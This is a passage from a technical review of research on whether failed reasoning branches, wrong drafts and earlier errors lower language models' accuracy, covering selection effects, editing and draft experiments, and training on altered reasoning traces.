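They worked with either the first or the last failed branch of each trace, and prepared three prefixes:

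- the trace up to the end of the failed branch
- the trace up to the start of the failed branch
- the trace up to the start of the failed branch, followed by a short summary of that branch

In all three cases they deleted everything that came later. The model then wrote eight continuations from each prefix, with no length limit, for a total of 11,520. The table shows how many reached the correct answer.

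| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 that failed branches "bias subsequent reasoning", and they add in the paper that current models do not fully "unsee" their earlier mistakes.

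In these 240 traces, the models were more likely to succeed when continuing from before the branch than from after it. But the conclusion is about failed branches in general, and Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer.

### How choosing wrong traces can produce a gain

Selecting only traces that end in a wrong answer can make any passage look harmful, even one that does no harm on average. The following calculation uses numbers invented for illustration.

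Suppose a model has a 0.50 chance of answering correctly from some prefix of its chain of thought, and it then writes one more passage. In half of the runs the passage raises that chance to 0.70, and in the other half it lowers it to 0.30, so the average effect is zero.

| Chance of success after the passage | Runs | Runs that end correctly | Runs that end wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 500 | 350 | 150 |
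| 0.30 | 500 | 150 | 350 |

Now take only the 500 runs that end wrongly. Most of them come from the unlucky half, so their average chance of success after the passage was

(150 × 0.70 + 350 × 0.30) / 500 = 0.42.

If an experimenter cuts these runs back to the start of the passage, their chance of success returns to 0.50, so removing the passage appears to add 8 points. Making the same cut in the 500 runs that end correctly would lower their average chance of success from 0.58 to 0.50, which cancels out the apparent gain.

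More generally, let p be the chance of success before the passage, v the chance after it, and σ² the variance of v across runs. If the average of v is p, the average among runs that end wrongly is

E[v(1 − v)] / (1 − p) = p − σ² / (1 − p).

Cutting back therefore appears to add σ² / (1 − p), which is 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08 in the example. This apparent gain is positive for any passage that changes the chance of success, including good reasoning, because advantages average to zero over everything the model might write.

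Sampling eight new continuations gives a better estimate of the chance of success from each prefix, but it does not solve the problem, because the prefixes still come from traces that went wrong.

Selection could account for a large part of the gain. If every R1 trace had a 0.24 chance of success before its last failed branch, selection would produce the whole 14-point gain only if the chance after the branch had a standard deviation of about 33 points. The same calculation for the first failed branch in gpt-oss-120b gives 23 points. These are large swings, but Bachmann and colleagues found falls of at least 30 points in 18 to 41 per cent of correct traces from reasoning models. Still, failed branches are not random passages, and entering one probably does some harm on average.

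*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) gives an example of how much the choice of traces matters. Zhou, Rong and Lin studied how often a model loses a correct answer by continuing to reason. They forced answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B every 512 tokens on MATH-500 problems, and found 379 traces in which one of the first four forced answers was correct. They selected these without looking at how the traces ended, then sampled four new continuations from the first correct answer in each.

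Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 12 of the 379 cases, the original trace had ended wrong. Only 47.9% of the new continuations from those points kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% from the others. A researcher who had studied only the 12 wrong traces would have estimated that continuing lowers accuracy by 52 points. The losses were concentrated in a few problems, so a sample of wrong traces is also a sample of unusual problems.

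The same caution applies to *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026). The paper cut failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026 at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In its examples, the success rate was high for early prefixes and dropped sharply for later ones. Traces chosen because they failed will show a decline on average, whether or not they contain abandoned branches.

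### The model may still be inside the branch

The prefix that keeps the branch ends with the failed steps. The sentence in which the model gives up the branch may come later, in the text that Feng and colleagues deleted. If so, the model has to continue from failed steps that it has not yet rejected.

In the train example, deleting the misreading before the model corrects itself raises the chance of success from 0.30 to 0.60, but deleting it afterwards raises the chance only from 0.90 to 0.92. An experiment has to delete the branch after the correction to show that mistakes still affect models once corrected. The editing experiment is closer to deleting the branch before the correction, which measures how much entering the branch lowered the chance of success.

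*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives evidence that an uncorrected mistake has a lasting influence. In one of its examples, a model working on a geometry problem wrongly assumes that the corners of a polygon lie on a circle. According to the paper, a model tends to rationalise such an early commitment in its later reasoning, and cutting the trace just before the commitment lets the model try a different approach. But the model in the example had not abandoned its assumption, so the example provides little evidence about the effect of a mistake that the model has already rejected.

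Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model can recover from a false statement in its trace. At 90 of the points where the model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence with a wrong answer and a false claim that the model had made an error. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2 per cent of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it ended up right 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent without the insertion. This small model recovered almost completely, but the inserted sentence was much shorter than a failed branch, and the sound reasoning before it remained in the trace.

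### What the summaries show

With R1, replacing a failed branch with a summary gave almost the same accuracy as removing it, differing by about one point, so the mere mention of a failed approach did little harm. With gpt-oss-120b, replacing the first failed branch with a summary raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, while removing it raised accuracy by 8.4. A short description may have been enough to lead that model back to the same idea.

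But a summary differs from the full branch in several ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The summary is shorter, leaves out the detailed errors, and may state that the approach failed before the model has reached that conclusion. Replacing the branch with neutral text of the same length would test the effect of length. Keeping the whole branch and adding a sentence that rejects it would test whether stating that the approach failed is enough to produce the same effect as the summary.

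The summaries also don't remove the selection problem. They start from the same point as the prefixes without the branch, and they describe branches from traces that later failed. The experiment leaves out branches that ruled out a bad approach and led to a correct answer, and summaries of those might have helped.

In other settings, information about a failure was useful. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to return to an earlier step when a branch failed. A program then deleted the branch from the model's input. They point out that the model may then repeat the mistake. Qwen3-4B solved noticeably more 4×4 Sudoku puzzles when the program replaced the branch with a short note on what the model had tried and why it failed. The note was reliable because an exact checker supplied the reason, and it is harder to get a reliable reason for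 a failed approach to a competition problem.

*Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) reports that on hard problems that involve finding something in an image, continuing from a failed attempt during training worked better than starting again. Failing to find the object in one part of the image probably helps because it rules that part out.

An abandoned branch can also contain work that the solution needs. On the 24 Game, Li and colleagues found the trace's own solution in 6.9 per cent of the viable branches that the model had abandoned, so deleting those branches would delete the solution.

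### A test that includes correct traces

A better test would stop each trace when the model abandons a branch. The experimenter would sample continuations with the branch in place, then delete the branch but keep the sentence that rejects it, and sample again. They would average the change in accuracy over all such traces, whether the original run succeeded or failed. If branches often rule out bad approaches or supply partial results, deleting them should lower accuracy in many of the traces that originally ended correctly.

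Deleting an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning from the same traces would also be a useful control. If that raised accuracy as much as deleting a failed branch, the gain would not be specific to failed branches.

Continuations from a prefix can also be compared with a fresh start from the question alone. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues that studies of this kind estimate what a prefix leads to but not whether it is better than starting over. It gives the fresh start as many tokens as the prefix and its continuation combined, and finds that most apparent turning points within traces result from differences in token budget. Feng and colleagues set no token limit, so their continuations did not run out of space. But they included no fresh start, so we can't tell whether the part of the trace before the branch helped.

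*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts both correct and wrong traces, keeping the first 75 per cent and letting the model rewrite the rest. The model often reached the same answer again from correct traces, and typically continued along a similar mistaken line from wrong ones. The cut falls at a fixed point and leaves earlier branches in place, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of removing those branches. It does show how different the two groups of prefixes are, so results from wrong traces may not apply to correct ones.

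### Removing earlier reasoning from picture puzzles

In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) removed earlier reasoning both when the model's current answer was wrong and when it was right. They used rebus puzzles, in which pictures, letters and their positions stand for a word or phrase. One puzzle shows the letters M and A inside a large E, which gives "M-A-in-E", or Maine. Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered "man-in-the-moon". Wrong answers to these puzzles often come from misinterpreting the picture, so this experiment bears more directly on the question of alternative readings than the mathematics experiments do.

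In 400 puzzles, Guo and colleagues looked for the first point where a model noticed a conflict with its preferred answer. They stopped the model there, before it could repair the answer. In one condition, the model continued with its earlier reasoning in place. In the other, it continued with only the puzzle, the task and a standardised statement of the evidence and the conflict.

| Outcome | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning removed | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning removed |
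|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed with its wrong answer | 34 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 21 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Changed a wrong answer to the correct one | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Lost a correct answer | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

Without the earlier reasoning, the rate at which the models kept a wrong answer fell by 31.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and by 38.6 for Qwen 3.8 Max. But the number of corrected answers rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. In most cases, the model abandoned its wrong answer without finding the right one.

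Removing the reasoning also led to more errors in cases where the model had been right. In total, the two models gave 59 correct answers out of 157 with their earlier reasoning and 58 without it. A researcher who tested only the cases where the model had been wrong would have seen correct answers rise from 11 to 18 out of 104, and might have concluded that removing the reasoning helps.

This design avoids the selection problem in the editing experiment because Guo and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the answer was right when they stopped the model, not by how the original trace ended. In practice, detecting a conflict doesn't show whether the model's answer is right, so the model can't remove its reasoning only in the cases where that would help.

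In a further test, the models made three independent attempts from each point and then chose among the answers. When Qwen 3.7 Plus had started with a wrong answer, it found the correct one at least once in 16 of 60 cases without its earlier reasoning and in 8 of 60 with it, which suggests that the earlier reasoning had narrowed its search. But it chose the correct answer in only 10 of those 16 cases, compared with 7 of the 8 with the earlier reasoning. Qwen 3.8 Max found the correct answer in 9 of 44 cases both with and without its earlier reasoning.

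The experiment is small, and Guo and colleagues removed all the earlier reasoning rather than one failed branch. This also shortened the input, and the extra errors may come from losing sound steps. They turned thinking off for Qwen 3.7 Plus and set it to a minimum for Qwen 3.8 Max, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning traces.

The removed text may also have contained a better interpretation that the model had passed over. Across the eleven models in the main study, between 7.7 and 60.2 per cent of the improvements a model found while reconsidering a puzzle were missing from its later reasoning.

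## Placing failed attempts in front of a model

Experimenters can also study mistakes by adding them. They give the model a question along with a failed attempt at it, then compare its accuracy with what it achieves on the question alone. The failed attempt usually comes from a separate run, so cases are not selected by whether the model's own run succeeded. In the editing experiment by Feng and colleagues, by contrast, every trace had ended in a wrong answer.

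### Wrong drafts in the prompt

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Contextual Drag* with 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, GPQA-Diamond, exam questions from MMLU-Redux, a code-reasoning test and the 24 Game. They use "contextual drag" to mean that failed attempts in a model's input bias its new attempts towards similar errors.

For each task, they collected solutions from the three open models that did best on it. They kept only the questions with at least two correct and two wrong solutions. Each model then answered every question 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. The drafts contained the finished solution but not the thinking behind it. They prompted the model to check each draft step by step, give a verdict, and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

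The table gives accuracy on the ten AIME 2024 problems and the 653 number puzzles that passed the filter. Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on mathematics, because of the cost.

| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | 24 Game, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | – | – | – |
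| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% | 78.3% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 63.1% | 79.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

Cheng and colleagues put the typical drop at 10 to 20 percentage points. It was often larger outside mathematics, and a single wrong draft lowered the scores of all eight open models by at least 20 points on both the 24 Game and MMLU-Redux. Ten AIME problems are a very small sample, but the effect was in the same direction on these two larger sets.

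One wrong draft had little effect on the strongest models. Across the four mathematics sets, it changed GPT-5's accuracy by between +1 and −6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by between 0 and −4. The problems were moderately difficult for the open models, but Gemini 3 Pro solved 91 to 99 per cent of them without a draft. A model that reliably solves a problem is probably also good at spotting the error in a weaker model's solution, so the results do not show how GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro would handle a wrong draft of a problem at the limit of their ability.

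Evidence on later models is more limited. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in a conversation, as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier replies. They report that performance fell by 38 per cent on spatial-reasoning problems and 40 per cent on coding for a group of models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell by at least another 14 per cent as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. But the group also included GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 2,048 thinking tokens. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, one wrong draft lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by at most 5 points. A higher limit on thinking tokens may explain some of that difference, although the tasks also differ.

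Another test of newer models, *CCTU* (2026), measured how often they corrected mistakes in using software tools after detailed feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 per cent of its errors and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19 per cent. Turning thinking on helped some models and made others worse. *CCTU* attributes the declines to models persisting with a wrong approach. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

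### Copied answers and the instruction to check

When shown two wrong drafts, gpt-oss-20b answered only 13 per cent of the questions correctly in both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the model must often have adopted the drafts' wrong answers, not just lost its ability to find the right one.

The large drop for gpt-oss-20b in mathematics also depends on the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft, one wrong draft lowered the model's scores on the four mathematics sets by 5 to 16 points, instead of 27 to 38. Perhaps the instruction led it to put too much effort into judging the draft and too little into solving the problem. But on GPQA-Diamond, the Nemotron and Qwen3 models did better with the instruction. So the size of the drop depends partly on how each model responds to the instruction.

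A real draft is sometimes correct, and correct drafts helped a great deal. On the AIME 2024 problems, gpt-oss-20b reached 73.1 per cent with a correct draft, compared with 51.9 per cent with none and 17.5 per cent with a wrong one. Suppose the model received its own solutions as drafts, and these were right 51.9 per cent of the time and had the same effects. Its expected accuracy would be

0.519 × 73.1 + 0.481 × 17.5 = 46.4 per cent,

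which is below what it achieves with no draft. The same rough calculation gives a loss of 4 to 5 points on the other three mathematics sets. This fits another result from the paper. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own previous answer, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts improved steadily.

Other models and procedures give different results. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that repeated refinement kept turning wrong answers into correct ones while losing few correct answers, and that having the model criticise its attempt in a separate step helped in most settings. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that models asked to revise their own answers on objective tasks behaved much as if answering afresh. A wrong draft can be harmful even where revision helps on average, because the average also includes the benefit of correct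 drafts.

### How closely new solutions follow the draft

A draft could lower a model's accuracy by distracting it, even if the model reuses nothing from the draft. To test whether models follow the draft's reasoning, Cheng and colleagues used the 24 Game, where every solution is an arithmetic expression that a program can turn into a tree. The numbers are the leaves, and each operation joins two branches. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into the other.

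In an invented example, the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the wrong draft is (8 × 3) + (2 − 1), which equals 25.

| New solution | Value | Distance from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (8 × 3) × (2 − 1) | 24 | 1 |
| (3 + 1) × (8 − 2) | 24 | 6 |

The first solution needs only one change, from "+" to "×" at the top of the tree. The second has a tree of the same shape, but six of its seven labels differ.

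On average, models wrote solutions closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not. This was still true when the prompt no longer included an invitation to reuse sound ideas, so that invitation alone does not explain the similarity. The higher average similarity could come from many solutions that resembled the draft slightly or from a smaller number that copied it outright.

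A failed draft may be one operation away from a correct solution, so staying close to it isn't necessarily a mistake, as the first row of the table shows. The distance measures how much the draft influenced the new solution, but only the drop in accuracy shows that this influence was harmful overall.

### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

An abandoned branch is usually one that the model has rejected, so the most relevant tests are those in which the model knows the draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues ran two such tests. In the first, they stated repeatedly in the prompt that the draft's answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. In the second, they kept only the original runs in which the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The table shows accuracy on problems from HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition.

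| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Wrong draft that the model rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0% | 48.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1% | 54.2% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 42.9% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 34.2% | 33.9% | 46.3% |

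Cheng and colleagues correctly conclude that a warning is not enough to remove the effect, but it made a large difference to some models. It more than halved Nemotron-32B's loss of accuracy on all four mathematics sets. It made gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fall further on all four. On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft, probably because the label ruled out one of the options.

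The encouraging results in the last column are subject to a selection effect, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. A model that works out the correct solution while checking a draft is more likely to reject the draft, so runs that rejected it would be more accurate than average even if the rejection itself did nothing. The result for gpt-oss-20b is more informative because, despite this advantage, the model's accuracy on three of the four mathematics sets remained more than 20 points below its accuracy without a draft. On the 24 Game and MMLU-Redux, the same model matched its accuracy without a draft once it had rejected the wrong one.

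Even after correctly rejecting a draft, models generally wrote 24 Game solutions that were closer to the draft than solutions written without one. For several models, this remaining influence did no measurable harm.

### Cleaning the draft and training the model to start again

If the harm comes from the wrong parts of a draft, removing them before the model solves the problem should help. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, the model rewrote the draft to correct its mistakes, then solved the problem given the new version. In the second, the model planned a strategy from the question alone, used the plan to pick out the useful steps of the draft, and solved the problem given only those steps.

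Filtering was more reliable than rewriting. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-20b scored 16.9 per cent with the original wrong draft, 33.3 per cent with a rewritten draft and 43.7 per cent with a filtered one, close to the 47.0 per cent it scored with no draft. A model that rewrites a draft works directly from the flawed reasoning, whereas the filtering plan comes from a fresh look at the question. In some cases, filtering beat the result without a draft. On HMMT 2025, for example, Nemotron-32B scored 92.0 per cent with filtering and 80.4 per cent with no draft. But both methods use at least twice the computation, and the model without a draft received no extra computation to match.

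They also trained gpt-oss-20b to start again after finding an error. The training set had 40,000 examples with a correct draft, in which the model confirmed the draft and reused its answer. Another 40,000 had a wrong draft, in which the model identified the error and then continued with a solution it had written without seeing any draft.

| Problems | Wrong draft, before training | Wrong draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after |
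|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.5% | 40.6% | 73.1% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.8% | 20.7% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
| HMMT 2024 | 13.3% | 19.2% | 70.3% | 44.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.2% | 27.8% | 76.8% | 49.1% |

The training made the model less vulnerable to wrong drafts but much worse at using correct ones. If half of the drafts were correct, average accuracy would stay about the same on AIME 2024 and fall by around 10 points on the other three sets. Guo and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they removed models' earlier reasoning about picture puzzles.

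### Mistakes that pile up in a long task

Like failed attempts at the same problem, errors earlier in a long task can make a model less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires almost no reasoning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 words. At every turn, it gets one word, looks up the word's number and adds that number to a running total.

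A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake does not automatically make every later turn wrong. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was, an effect called self-conditioning. Greater model size solved the problem of long inputs but did not prevent self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

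Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern in the context. The models also no longer had their thinking from earlier turns, and their new traces did not refer back to their earlier answers. The second reason would not apply to a branch abandoned partway through a trace, because that branch stays in the trace as the model continues.

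*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about reasoning models. In long outputs with many separately checkable parts, both reasoning models and ordinary ones were more likely to get a part wrong when more of the earlier parts were wrong. Differences in difficulty could explain this correlation, however. Sinha and colleagues rule out that explanation for their own task by controlling the errors in the history.

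They also tried two remedies. Asking the model to check its previous total at every turn gave mixed results, partly because the checks took up space and contained errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. That is possible in this task because the model needs only the latest total, but a proof may depend on something from many pages earlier.

### Agents that repeat a failed call

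An agent is a model that acts by calling software tools. When a call fails, the program that runs the agent usually adds both the call and the error message to the model's input. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this makes the agent less likely to repeat the call, using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

It made repetition more likely. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure. To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, which separates the total change into two parts:

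log P(call after failure) − log P(call before) =
[log P(call after neutral reply) − log P(call before)] + [log P(call after failure) − log P(call after neutral reply)].

Having the text of the call in the input accounted for 83 per cent of the increase, and learning that the call had failed accounted for the rest. The models seem to have copied the call largely because it was in the input, whatever the message said about it. An instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability of repeating the call almost unchanged, while replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed most of the increase.

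Deleting the failed call altogether was the worst option. When one of these models carried out 24 tasks by itself, 31 per cent of its failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting failed calls raised this to 80 per cent. Deletion restored the earlier input, and because the model always chose the most likely next token, it made the same call again. Random sampling, which most studies of reasoning traces use, would give it a chance to make a different call.

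Blocking the exact text of failed calls reduced repeats to 8 per cent but did not increase the number of tasks the model completed, so repetition was not the only obstacle. Larger models in the same family copied less, and Gumaan warns against extending the trend to much larger ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about today's reasoning models, but they show that a model can repeat a mistake even when the input clearly labels it as a mistake.

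### A stray step in a partial solution

In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the error inside the solution. They took the beginning of a correct solution to an AIME problem, added a step from a solution to a different problem, and let the model continue. In one example, the added step solves an unrelated quadratic equation after the solution has worked out six of the seven terms of a sum. The model ignores the step and calculates the seventh term.

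Models often failed to recover in this way. The experiment compared models that had only learned to imitate another model's traces with models that had also, or instead, gone through reinforcement learning. For Gemma3-12B, the stray step lowered accuracy from 23.6 to 11.5 per cent after imitation alone, and from 26.4 to 16.2 per cent after reinforcement learning as well. In all four pairs of models, the one with reinforcement learning was more accurate after the stray step, by 4 to 7 percentage points in three pairs and by 29 in the fourth, Qwen2.5-32B. The two models in that fourth pair had the same starting point but were trained separately, so other differences in their training may have contributed to the gap.

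A stray step is an unusual mistake because it has nothing to do with the problem. It should therefore be easy to recognise, and it doesn't suggest a plausible wrong answer. But it is also an off-policy edit, which may disrupt the model's reasoning. A believable mistake of the model's own could be more harmful because it is harder to reject, or less harmful because the model can continue from it more easily.

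### From drafts to abandoned branches

Cheng and colleagues suggest that failed branches within a trace may have a similar effect to wrong drafts, but they leave the question to future work. A draft is a complete solution with a final answer, and models often adopt that answer, judging by the results on multiple-choice questions. Many abandoned branches stop before reaching an answer, which alone could make them less harmful than drafts.

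The drafts also came mostly from other models. On each task, three of the tested models supplied the drafts, so they sometimes received their own. On AIME 2024, one wrong draft lowered the scores of these three by 14 to 24 points and those of the other five open models by 13 to 34. The ranges overlap, and the three received a mixture of their own and others' drafts, so we can't tell whether a model's own mistakes affect it less.

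A branch could influence a model more than a draft because of where the text appears. A draft is in the prompt as something to check, whereas a branch is part of the reasoning the model is continuing. Li, Shi and Li found that gpt-oss-20b followed a trace far more often when it was presented as the model's own thinking than when it was part of a new request. A test with drafts could therefore underestimate the influence of a branch.

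A model usually also has a reason for leaving a branch, such as a contradiction, which can help it choose what to do next. The closest equivalent is the runs in which a model rejected a draft for itself, and most models did about as well in those runs as without a draft. The small model that Zhou and colleagues tested also recovered almost fully from a false statement in its trace once it could continue reasoning. Both results suggest that a rejected mistake does much less harm than one the model still accepts, although gpt-oss-20b is a clear exception in mathematics.

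The evidence is weaker still for alternative readings of a question. Cheng and colleagues did not sort their drafts by type of error, so their results combine misreadings with wrong methods and calculation errors. A model can check a calculation by repeating it, but checking a solution line by line may not reveal a misreading, because every step can follow correctly from it.

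## Teaching or allowing models to explore and backtrack

A failed attempt that doesn't contribute to the answer in its own trace may still be useful in training, because the model can learn from it how to recognize and abandon a dead end. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make each next token of finished traces more likely, so the model learns to imitate whatever those traces contain, including detours. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and earns a reward, usually when a program confirms that the final answer is correct. Training then makes the text of rewarded attempts more likely.

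An abandoned branch therefore has two values, which need different experiments. Its value for the answer at hand is its causal contribution to one model's answer to one question. Its value as a training example compares two models on new questions:

accuracy after training on traces with such branches − accuracy after training on the same traces without them.

In the train example, the misreading halved the chance of a correct answer when the model made it, and an experimenter could delete it afterwards without making a correct answer less likely. But "Wait, 3 on each side" makes sense only after the misreading, so a model trained on error-free traces gets no examples of this kind of correction.

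### Training on damaged traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (February 2025), Li, Cao and colleagues reported an early test of what a model learns from a trace. They took 4,618 correct traces that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview had written for mathematics problems, damaged them in different ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, on each version. To damage the structure, they had another language model divide the traces into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

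| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.2% |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3% |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70 per cent of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| A third of the steps deleted | 62.3% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
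| A third of the steps replaced | 63.7% |
| All steps replaced | 44.5% |

For the untrained model, Li and colleagues print an average of 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2.

They conclude that a model learns from the structure of a trace and very little from the content of individual steps. Shuffling all the steps removed most of the benefit of training, while training on traces that ended in a wrong answer worked almost as well as training on correct ones.

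The contrast between structure and content depends on the amount of damage. With a third of the steps affected, structural damage lowered scores by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as wrong answers (3.2) or randomising 70 per cent of the digits (4.3). Randomising every digit did the most harm. Differences of three or four points may also be noise, since removing a fifth of words such as "wait" gave a lower average than removing half of them (62.3 against 65.9 per cent).

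Deleting every step left only the polished solution that follows the thinking. Li and colleagues infer from the poor result that models need examples of errors and dead ends. But the deletion also removed all the correct working and made the trained model's responses much shorter, and they acknowledge that the shorter length may have lowered accuracy. Replacing the steps avoided the length problem and did even more harm. The model trained on these traces often referred to earlier approaches that did not exist. A model trained on shuffled steps learned the wording of backtracking without its function. It began more than 92 per cent of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

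None of these versions removed only the abandoned branches, so the experiment measures the value of connected reasoning rather than the value of those branches.

### Trimming the middle of long traces

In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed one continuous stretch from the middle of each long trace. In s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 questions with traces, they kept the first and last 100 steps. They chose this cutoff to remove about a fifth of all tokens, and they left traces with too few steps whole. In a sample of 100,000 traces from OpenThoughts3, a larger set, they kept the first and last 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500 after fine-tuning.

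| Model and training set | Full traces | Trimmed traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1K-1.1 | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, s1K-1.1 | 63.9% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, OpenThoughts3 | 65.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, OpenThoughts3 | 59.0% | 60.0% |

Leaving out the middle did not lower the models' average accuracy, but the gains are too small to show that the middle had been harmful. Almost all of the improvement in the first row comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 64.4 to 68.9 per cent, or slightly more than one problem out of 30. Weaker base models gained little or nothing.

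The middle also contains much more than abandoned branches. Three language models labelled a sample of steps by function. Backtracking made up 14 per cent of the middle steps in s1K-1.1 and 13 per cent in OpenThoughts3. The corresponding figures were 5 and 9 per cent at the start of the traces, and 13 and 8 per cent at the end. Ordinary deduction made up 54 and 39 per cent of the middle steps. Hwang and colleagues suspect that much of this deduction belongs to attempts that the model later drops, but they say they cannot tell from their labels whether a step is redundant.

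Other ways of shortening the traces did worse than trimming. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on a random selection of steps, its average fell to 70.9 per cent. Random selection breaks the reasoning in many places, rather than once as trimming does, so the result fits the finding that connected steps matter. Training on traces condensed by Claude Sonnet 4 lowered the average to 60.1 per cent, even though Claude was told to keep every essential step. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the rewriting disrupted the wording and structure of the reasoning. The rewriting also aimed to halve the length, a much deeper cut than trimming made.

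Their reinforcement-learning experiment comes closer to separating a step's value for reaching an answer from its value for training. The model could use its whole trace to reach an answer, but the training update ignored the middle fifth. Average accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B was 52.4 per cent with this method, compared with 51.2 per cent with ordinary training. For the base version of the model, it rose from 25.8 to 34.5 per cent, mostly because of MATH-500. Training may therefore not need to reinforce all the text that a model uses while answering. The experiment did not test ignoring a different fifth of the trace, so the benefit may not be specific to the middle.

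### How many backtracks to demonstrate

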